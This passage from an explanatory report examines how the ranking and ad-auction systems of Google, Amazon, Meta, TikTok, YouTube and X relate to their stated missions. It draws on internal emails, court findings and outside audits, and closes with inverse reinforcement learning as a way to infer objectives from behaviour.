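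The emails also record how Google worded the goal for its employees. Thakur had drafted an objective with a percentage for growth in commercial queries. A colleague, Ellen West, feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations and asked him to remove the number. The version for company-wide circulation gave the objective as "Ensure Google is an essential part of the fulfillment of commercial intent". Thakur still wanted the goal shared with the ads team to be the full statement, including the growth target. An employee who read only the circulated version might have thought that Google had a broad aspiration and no numerical target.

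Gomes ended the exchange by agreeing that the team was "getting too close to the money". He was happy to aim for more users and queries, and to help investigate a loss of queries, but he didn't want his team to help with a loss of revenue. He worried that "growth is all we are thinking about".

### The Chrome change that reduced searches

Google once shipped something that people valued even though it reduced use, and Meta's lawyers could have used a similar example from Instagram. In late 2018, Google changed the suggestions in Chrome's address bar, which people use both to search and to go directly to a page. The executives who discussed the change in Dischler's *Re: Important SQV Update* (2023) considered it better for users. The change reduced the number of searches by about as much as Google had expected, and the ads team had approved it before launch.

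By April 2019 the executives were discussing whether to undo the change because of the revenue shortfall. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, objected that undoing it would be worse for users and demoralize his engineers. He proposed other ways to recover the lost searches, including new kinds of suggestions and an experiment that moved search suggestions nearer the top of the list. Fox agreed that the change was better for users but doubted that it mattered much to them, and he thought the revenue at stake was meaningful.

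Sabharwal also conceded that, in hindsight, they probably wouldn't have launched the change until they could balance it with others that increased searches. Under such a rule, Chrome could still ship a change that reduced searches, as long as its launches together increased them. A launch test on any single feature would not reveal this rule.

On May 3, Dischler asked his colleagues, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He raised the rollback again and suggested quick changes, such as more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page. He added that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". He explained at length that the ads team needed money, but he didn't want anyone to conclude that Google was making changes for that reason. The exchange ends before the group reaches a decision.

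These executives propose changes to the address bar, the new-tab page and the mobile layout, all of which affect how often people search and what they see first. None of them proposes in these emails to rank web pages by revenue, which is consistent with Google's statement that its ads systems don't affect organic results. That statement doesn't cover layout, however, and a person who has to scroll past two screens of ads may never see the organic results. Most of the pressure from the ads team would therefore not have been visible in the ranking code.

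### How an ad auction ranks

Google argues that ads can help searchers. In testimony published by The Capitol Forum (2023), Adam Juda, who worked on Google's ads, gave the example of a search for overnight delivery of Mother's Day flowers. He expected the ads to be more likely than the organic results to offer flowers that would arrive in time. This is plausible, because only florists who can deliver by the next day have a good reason to pay for that click.

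Most real ad auctions add a quality term to the simple product of bid and predicted probability:

score = bid × P(action) + quality term

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for the action, such as a click. The quality term raises or lowers the total based on the ad itself, for example lowering it if people tend to hide the ad or its landing page is misleading. Meta describes its auction in nearly these terms and calls the result "total value". Google's formula is more complicated but combines the same factors.

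Here are two invented bidders for Juda's search, with scores in cents each time Google shows the ad.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | P(click) | Bid × P(click) | Quality term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National gift retailer | $3.00 | 0.02 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Local florist | $1.50 | 0.06 | 9 | +1 | 10 |

The florist wins with half the retailer's bid. In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays only the minimum needed to stay in first place. The florist needs a score of 5, and the quality term contributes 1, so it pays 4 cents divided by 0.06, or about 67 cents a click.

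The bid represents the advertiser's interests, since it reflects what a click is worth to the business. Multiplying it by the chance of a click would give the platform's expected revenue if advertisers paid their full bids. The chance of a click also partly represents the user's interests, because people tend to click on relevant ads, but they click on misleading ads too. The quality term can correct for that, and the platform decides how many cents of revenue a better experience is worth. As with quality scores in a feed, including the term doesn't prove that a company cares about more than long-run revenue.

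### What the court found about ad prices

The platform's interest is clearest in its pricing rules. Judge Mehta found that Google had raised search ad prices by adjusting the auction, using methods employees called "knobs". One of them, "squashing", raised the runner-up's score so that the winner had to pay more.

In the florist's auction, suppose Google treats the retailer's chance of a click as 3 percent instead of 2. The retailer's score rises from 5 to 8. The florist still wins and the searcher sees the same ad, but the florist now pays 7 cents divided by 0.06, or $1.17 a click, which is 75 percent more. Neither business has changed its bid or can see why the price went up.

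Another knob sometimes swapped two ads with similar scores, which gave the leading advertiser a reason to bid more. Dischler testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by around 5 percent for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10 percent for some queries. The judge found that Google set prices without considering what its rivals charged. Google argued that its ads had improved and that advertisers were paying for better clicks. Better ads may explain part of the increase, but squashing raises the price of a click without improving it.

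These findings are the firmest evidence in the case that Google built part of a ranking system to raise revenue. In 1998, Brin and Page predicted a bias toward advertisers. The findings fit that prediction only loosely, because here the advertisers paid too much. Google's mission doesn't mention advertisers, so it gives no guidance on how Google should treat them.

### Remedies and appeals

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2, 2025) sets out Judge Mehta's remedies. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine, but he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He also required the company to disclose material changes to its ad auctions so that it can't quietly fine-tune them to raise prices. This is the only remedy directed at how either ranking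 system works.

Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of past misconduct to buy future default placements, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the verdict overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

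Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the DOJ and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. They are also fighting in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the judge's order.

In a separate case about the software that places ads on other companies' websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law but declined to break up the business. She ordered Google to change its behavior in ways that limit its ability to favor itself, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges let Google keep the tools it had used illegally to compete.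 He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

### Amazon's search results

Amazon's aim of being "Earth's most customer-centric company" implies that it shouldn't rank a paid listing above a product that would suit the customer better. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon routinely does so.

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Amazon crowds its search results with ads, including irrelevant ones that employees classed as "defects". They also allege that its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more defects because the advertising revenue was worth it, and that Amazon favors its own products over others it knows are better. Amazon denies breaking the law and says its practices have given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery.

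An irrelevant ad can increase Amazon's profit even if it reduces sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best organic result sells 5 percent of the time and earns Amazon $2 per sale, or an average of 10 cents each time a shopper sees it. An ad in the same place sells only 3 percent of the time, which earns Amazon 6 cents per view. But 8 percent of shoppers click on the ad, and the advertiser pays 75 cents per click, which adds another 6 cents. Amazon makes 12 cents instead of 10, while purchases fall by 40 percent. The ad would therefore pass a launch test based on profit but fail one based on purchases. The FTC will need Amazon's real numbers to prove its claim.

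According to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that urges officials not to settle, the FTC also alleges that Amazon penalizes sellers who charge less on other sites, in some cases by suppressing their products in search results. Amazon has replied that no store would want to promote a bad deal. That is a reasonable defense for a single purchase, because a shopper is better off not buying a product on Amazon if it costs less elsewhere. But a seller who depends on Amazon may respond by raising the price on other sites, and then shoppers pay more wherever they buy. "Customer-centric" could describe a policy that protects shoppers from overpaying on Amazon or one that protects them from higher prices everywhere, and the product would rank differently under each.

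The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Amazon had changed its product search to favor items that were more profitable for the company. People who had worked on the project told the newspaper that Amazon's lawyers objected to adding profit to the algorithm directly, and that engineers instead added variables that correlated with it. If that is right, someone could read the whole ranking formula and find no term for profit, even though the system was built to raise it.

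Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It did say that long-term profitability is one of the metrics it considers when testing new search features, but that it doesn't decide on that metric alone. Its denial therefore covers the ranking formula but not these tests, which could make the ranking more profitable even if the formula doesn't include profit. Researchers have also tested Amazon's rankings without relying on either side's account.

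In 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed another suit against Amazon, alleging that it manipulated its ad pricing to secretly overcharge advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. The complaint resembles the finding against Google, but it is unproven. If the FTC wins, the case would show that Amazon put revenue ahead of its advertisers, which its mission arguably permits.

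*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the trial in the 2023 case is due to begin in Seattle on March 29, 2027, before a judge without a jury. In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the case. The trial date could move, because a California judge has called the January start of a related state trial unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the delay should push back the other trials.

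### Meta's revenue from scam ads

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. In one, from late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another, it estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged suspected scammers more in its auctions. The documents also included a warning that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system personalizes ads based on past behaviour. This follows from the auction formula. If the model learns only that a person clicked, it can't distinguish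 someone who was interested from someone who was fooled.

The higher charges could serve either users or revenue, depending on their size. For example, a suspected scammer who bids $5.00 a click and has a 4 percent chance of a click gets a score of 20 cents. If the best honest ad scores 12 cents and there is no penalty, the scammer wins and pays 12 cents divided by 0.04, or $3.00 a click. If Meta subtracts 6 cents from the scammer's score, the scammer still wins, with 14 cents, but pays $4.50 a click. Users see the same scam, and Meta earns half as much again from it. If Meta subtracts 10 cents, the honest ad wins, which protects users from the scam.

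Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. If so, the penalties were often large enough to change who won the ad auctions. Stone also said the 10 percent estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's efforts against fraud. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

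Another document is harder to reconcile with that defense. In early 2025, managers told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Zuckerberg later made a similar distinction when he told a jury that Instagram's milestones were not goals. If the figure did work as a limit, it resembles Facebook's refusal in 2020 to make a safety change that would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions", although here the company was protecting revenue directly. Neither constraint can be inferred from Meta's mission of human connection, though few people would think scam ads served that mission.

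Meta faces several lawsuits over scam ads. The Consumer Federation of America is suing the company and disputes its claim to immunity under Section 230 (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Facebook users argue before a federal appeals court that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). Three people who say they lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes sued Meta in September 2026 (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). The next month, Rhode Island alleged that Meta had profited from scam ads and helped to create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

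Meta asked a court to dismiss one such suit, arguing that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Nobody could reasonably expect Meta to catch every scam, but it can choose how certain of fraud it must be before it turns away an advertiser's money, and the documents concern that threshold. If the threshold were 95 percent, Meta would keep accepting ads from a group of advertisers of whom nine in ten were frauds.

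## Audits and experiments run from outside

Researchers outside a company can see what a ranking system shows people, and they can often change one thing about a user, a feed or an ad and check whether the output changes. They can't look up Meta's fraud threshold or find out which launches Google rejected, but their evidence doesn't depend on what a company chose to publish or which documents a lawyer showed a jury.

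| Design | What researchers do | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Run accounts that imitate users, and vary one action | The system's response to that action | Real people don't behave like scripts |
| Donated data | Collect what volunteers' own accounts show them | What real users see | The user's choices are mixed up with the system's |
| Ranked and chronological feeds side by side | Compare two feeds for the same person | What ranking adds to the person's choice of accounts | Earlier ranking influenced whom the person follows |
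| Randomized experiments | Assign people to different feeds or settings | The effect on people | They usually last weeks and test a whole feed at once |
| Paired ads | Run two ads with the same audience, budget and schedule | The platform's response to an ad's content | Platforms report little about who saw an ad |

### Watching, liking and following on TikTok

Boeker and Urman (2022) ran an early audit of TikTok with sock-puppet accounts, reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*. They found that following a creator changed an account's recommendations more than which videos it liked or how much of each video it watched. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit in January and February 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that watching had the largest effect.

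In each test, the researchers ran two new accounts at the same time on TikTok's website. For example, both accounts might watch every video to the end, but only one would also like every video tagged with topics such as cooking or cats. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, and the researchers compared the hashtags on the videos each account received. Playing videos on the chosen topics four times brought noticeably more videos on those topics. Playing them twice brought only slightly more than playing them once, and stopping halfway had little effect.

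This fits the leaked TikTok formula, which rewards expected playtime. But the researchers themselves found a serious flaw in the comparison with likes and follows. They used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, although TikTok's records did include actions taken in the phone app. The audit may therefore have compared watching with two actions that never reached the recommender.

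The differences were also small compared with the noise. Two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the 2022 study. Watching some videos for longer lowered the similarity between paired accounts by 1 to 2 percent, on a looser measure. The older result is also in doubt, because Mosnar and colleagues noticed that in some earlier audits, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to show interest in for less time than the rest. TikTok may have changed its recommender between the audits, or one of the audits may have measured it badly.

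*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used TikTok's Android app, which should avoid the problem of missing likes. Its software learns by trial and error which actions bring videos closer to a chosen topic and mood. Suppose the goal is a score of 1 for both eating disorders and sadness. A video that scores 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.45 away from the goal, out of a maximum of 1.41, so the software earns a reward of 0.68. In one experiment, TikTok served the software's account twice as much negative mental-health content as a control account. This shows how far an account can steer the feed on purpose, but not how often an ordinary teenager, who isn't trying to steer it, would get a similar feed.

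All these audits measure what TikTok treats as evidence of interest. A recommender built to maximize viewing time would respond to replays, but so would one built to "bring joy", because people replay videos they enjoy.

### YouTube's "Not interested" button

YouTube says it wants to recommend videos that satisfy people, and its engineers have listed dismissals among the satisfaction labels they train on. If YouTube does train on dismissals, telling it that you don't want a video should change what it recommends. Two audits tested this in 2022 and got very different results.

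Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 139 sock-puppet accounts in August 2022. Each account watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos on one political or antireligious topic, until the topic filled between 20 and 37 percent of its top homepage recommendations. The account then tried one method of removing the topic, up to 40 times in a row. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77 percent, and pressing "Don't recommend channel" removed 49 percent. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic became somewhat more common.

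The samples were small. Five accounts tried each method on each topic, and the researchers recorded ten homepage recommendations from each account, so a fall from 42 percent to 2 percent means a drop from 21 unwanted videos out of 50 to one. None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video, which probably depend more on the video than on the viewer.

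*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used real people instead. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The button sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and no signal in a control group (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*). The volunteers donated data on more than half a billion recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. "Not interested" prevented only 11 percent of unwanted recommendations (Android Central, *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). "Don't recommend channel" prevented the most, at 43 percent (Screen Rant).

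Much of the gap between 88 and 11 percent probably comes from how people use the button. The sock puppets pressed it repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing else. A volunteer might press it once on a video about cars and then watch three more videos about cars, giving YouTube conflicting signals. The two audits also counted different things. Mozilla checked whether later recommendations resembled the rejected video, which makes a button that blocks the whole channel look more effective. Liu and colleagues counted every video on the topic, including those YouTube recommended from other channels after an account had blocked some.

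So YouTube does respond to the button, but an occasional press may not outweigh a lot of viewing. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, about 44 percent of American YouTube users didn't know the button existed, so the model can't learn from their annoyance unless they express it another way.

### Twitter's ranking against its users' preferences

Comparing a person's ranked feed with the chronological one helps separate what the system selected from what the person chose. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each feed before the person could see them. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

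Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18.

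Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Together, these results look like the problem that Elon Musk's later goal of "unregretted user-seconds" was meant to address.

Milli and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and one was wrong. They expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms pick ranking systems that bring people back. Instead, people felt more of all four emotions. Someone who knew the company's metric could still have wrongly predicted how the feed would make people feel.

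The researchers also simulated a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore conflict with serving "the public conversation", if that means a conversation between people who disagree. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

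### AI agents on X after the 2024 election

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues tried to make sock puppets behave more like people. They gave the language model GPT-4o descriptions of 14 invented Americans, based on census and polling data, and had it run 80 X accounts for each. The 1,120 accounts browsed from November 5 to 28, 2024, alternating between the ranked and chronological feeds. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

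The main measure is an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of posts in the ranked feed ÷ share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed, and ranking amplified them by 39 percent on average, to about 5.4 percent. Ranking amplified toxic posts by 80 percent for accounts with left-leaning personas, but the estimate for right-leaning ones was −4 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero. It amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups, 22 and 25 percent. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, and it reduced them by 17 percent for right-leaning ones.

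The split on toxicity appears to conflict with the 2023 results, in which Milli and colleagues found that ranking increased hostility toward political opponents for users on both the left and the right. But the two studies measured different things. Morosini and colleagues used software to detect abusive language, while Milli and colleagues asked readers whether an author was expressing hostility, which a politely worded tweet can do. Morosini and colleagues also found that posts setting groups against each other were amplified on both sides, by 37 percent for left-leaning accounts and 26 percent for right-leaning ones. X could also have changed its system in the almost two years between the studies.

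Several features of the audit could have affected the size of its results. All the accounts were new, the audit ran in the weeks around an election, which are unusual, and the researchers told the model to act on at least one in every five posts. X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the ratio measures the effect of switching feeds, not just of reordering the same posts.

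The researchers also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, but kept the persona the same. Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no reliable effect. For particular personas, the effects were larger but went in different directions, so an audit that reported only averages would have missed them.

### Do feeds match people's values?

Mission statements often invoke values such as community, creativity or free expression. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X's ranking favors posts that express what its users say they value. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to score the values expressed in posts. To isolate the effect of ranking,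 they looked only at posts from accounts each person followed and checked which ones X promoted into the ranked feed.

People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. The correlations are weak, but the change of sign is striking because X started from posts that people had more or less asked for.

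Replies may explain part of it. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies didn't, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Since X has weighted a predicted reply much more heavily than a like, a person who argues with posts she dislikes may cause X to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replying has this effect, and they had only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The AI agents in the 2024 audit never replied, so their own replies can't explain why the left-leaning ones got more toxic posts.

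Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The results for likes and reposts don't support such a broad claim. The narrower finding is more useful here because it suggests that a company could bring its feed closer to users' values by changing which kinds of engagement it counts.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tests a feed, built by some of the same researchers, that ranks posts directly by values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a formula multiplies each weight by the post's score for that value and adds up the results. An engagement formula has the same form but uses predicted clicks instead of values. In a first experiment, in March 2025, 141 people compared their ordinary X feed with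 one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time. In a second, in July, 250 people set the weights themselves and recognized the resulting feed 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent in both experiments.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the new feed's order with X's for the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of posts, 0 when they agree on half, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.06, so the two feeds agreed on about 53 percent of pairs. The researchers take this to mean that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see.

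That conclusion is a little too strong. X's ranking had already chosen the experiment's posts, perhaps 210 of them, from a much larger number. If X had used the person's values in that selection, the order within it could still look random. A correlation near zero also means that the two orders are unrelated, which is a weaker finding than a conflict between them. And people's ability to recognize a feed doesn't show whether they would keep using it.

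### Switching real users between feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent experiment of this kind on X. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on and off separately.

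Turning ranking on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning ranking on had no detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or wellbeing. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of the political measures.

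This asymmetry may explain an earlier disagreement. In a large study during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that ranking had no political effect. But on X, people who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If something similar happened on Facebook, an experiment that only turned ranking off would have started too late to detect it.

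Another possible explanation is that people who had been using the chronological feed may react differently from everyone else, because X turns ranking on by default and they had chosen to switch. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but not for personality. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and roughly 15 percent of the whole sample said they had not stuck with their assigned feed.

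The researchers also found that posts from news organizations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed but 11 percent of the ranked one, while posts from entertainment accounts made up 42 percent and 52 percent. X later said that serving the public conversation involves helping people find "reliable and credible information". A reader who believed this would have expected ranking to promote news, or at least not to cut its share by more than half. The result would have been less surprising to someone who knew only that X was a free app with ads.

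Conservative posts rose from 15 to 17 percent of the feed. An earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners, also favored right-wing content, so the tilt may not be due to Musk, who endorsed Trump in 2024. A system that maximizes engagement could produce it unintentionally if conservative posts draw more replies or reposts. Somebody at X could also have added it on purpose. The experiment would give the same result either way, so determining whether the tilt was deliberate would require code or internal documents. X has since replaced the model and changed its weights, so the effect may have changed or disappeared.

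### Amazon's own brands

The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon ranks its own products above better ones, and Amazon denies breaking the law. Two groups tested the ranking without relying on either side.

In October 2021, Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin published an investigation in The Markup based on 3,492 popular Amazon searches from that January. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on its site made up about 6 percent of the products in the sample but took the top position in nearly 20 percent of searches. To check whether quality could explain this, the reporters trained a model to predict which of two listings Amazon would put first. Whether a product was one of Amazon's own was enough by itself to predict the order correctly about 70 percent of the time, while customer ratings and review counts were much less informative.

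Amazon replied that it doesn't favor its own brands in search results, and that many of the listings in question were "merchandising placements", which it doesn't count as search results. Shoppers saw them in the same grid as the other listings. Like Google's statement that ads don't affect organic results, Amazon's denial depends on what the company counts as part of its ranking system.

Ratings and reviews are rough measures of quality, however. The Markup couldn't see how often shoppers bought each product after searching, or how often they returned it. If Amazon's batteries sell unusually well to people who search for batteries, a ranking that maximized purchases would put them near the top even if Amazon gave them no special treatment.

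Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay made a closer comparison in their 2023 paper *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*. They recorded real searches through a browser extension installed by a panel of shoppers, then compared the positions of Amazon's brands with those of products that were similar in price, ratings and other characteristics shoppers can see. Amazon's brands still ranked higher. Their advantage was 30 to 60 percent as large as the one sellers get by paying for a sponsored listing.

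This is good evidence that Amazon's products get better positions than their visible qualities justify. It is weaker evidence that Amazon ranks by profit, because Amazon has data the researchers lack, such as returns and complaints. Amazon might promote its own products because few people return them, which would be customer-centric, or because it makes more money on them, as the Wall Street Journal's sources described in 2019. Researchers can't distinguish these motives from search positions, but they could with a record of the launch tests.

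The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that Amazon was dropping dozens of its house brands, so neither study is a reliable guide to how often shoppers see them today.

### Who sees an ad

An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook makes this decision in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought sets of ads with the same budget, target audience and schedule but different content, so any difference in who saw them had to come from Facebook's delivery system or from how people responded to the ads.

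The audience was up to 90 percent male for lumber industry job ads, up to 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and up to 75 percent Black for taxi job ads. Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They built audiences with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's reports on where people saw the ad.

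One test helped show where in the process the skew arose. The researchers made the pictures in some ads almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still detect the image. Facebook delivered these ads to nearly the same skewed audiences as the ads with visible pictures. People can't have been reacting to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and predicted who would be interested.

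The auction combines that predicted chance of a click with advertisers' bids, so cashier ads can skew toward women without anyone at Facebook intending it. Lambrecht and Tucker found an even less direct cause in another 2019 study. They ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed equally at men and women, and over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it than men were. But other advertisers were paying more to reach women, so a system that tried to get the most for the advertiser's budget showed the ad to more men.

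Skewed delivery of job ads might also reflect who is qualified. When the campaign group Global Witness advertised jobs on Facebook in Britain in 2021, 96 percent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men. Most mechanics are men, so Facebook could argue that it was finding suitable applicants.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a 2021 paper by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, addresses this argument by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that require the same qualifications at employers whose workforces have different gender balances. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. A system that considered only qualifications would show both ads to audiences with about the same share of women, whatever the share among qualified drivers online that day. A gap between the two ads therefore can't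 come from qualifications or from how many women were online.

On Facebook, the Instacart ad reached a larger share of women than the Domino's ad did, and the researchers found similar gaps in ads for software engineers and sales staff. They didn't find this skew on LinkedIn. The Facebook result suggests that its system had learned who usually takes each job and was reproducing the pattern. It doesn't show that Facebook intended this, though US discrimination law can apply to some practices with unintended unequal effects.

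Meta has since changed this system, so the 2019 and 2021 audits describe an earlier version. In 2022 it settled a case about housing ads with the US Department of Justice. In January 2023 it began comparing the people who had seen a housing ad with the wider audience the advertiser had chosen, and adjusting delivery to narrow differences by sex and estimated race. It said it would extend the method to job and credit ads in the United States. At the time of the audits, Meta's mission was to "bring the world closer together". A reader could not have predicted from this that the company would show two equivalent driving jobs to different people, or that it would change the system only after a lawsuit over housing.

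## What observed behaviour can and cannot show about an objective

The outside audits could show that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and that Amazon's brands ranked above similar products, but not what either system was optimizing. More data of the same kind might not have helped. Computer scientists have long studied how to infer a goal from behaviour, and they have worked out which parts of the problem further observation can solve.

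### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an agent behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make its behaviour optimal. Usually a great many would, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every behaviour is then equally good. X's 2025 code is an accidental example, because its public weights were all zero, so every post gets the same score and any feed is compatible with the formula.

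*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about the goal behind observed behaviour. The first is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units differ. The second kind matters, and it arises when different goals happen to favour the same behaviour in the one environment observed. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and watching her for another year won't settle which. Closing the motorway might settle it, if she then had to choose between a fast road with lights and a slow one without. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to eliminate the second kind of ambiguity.

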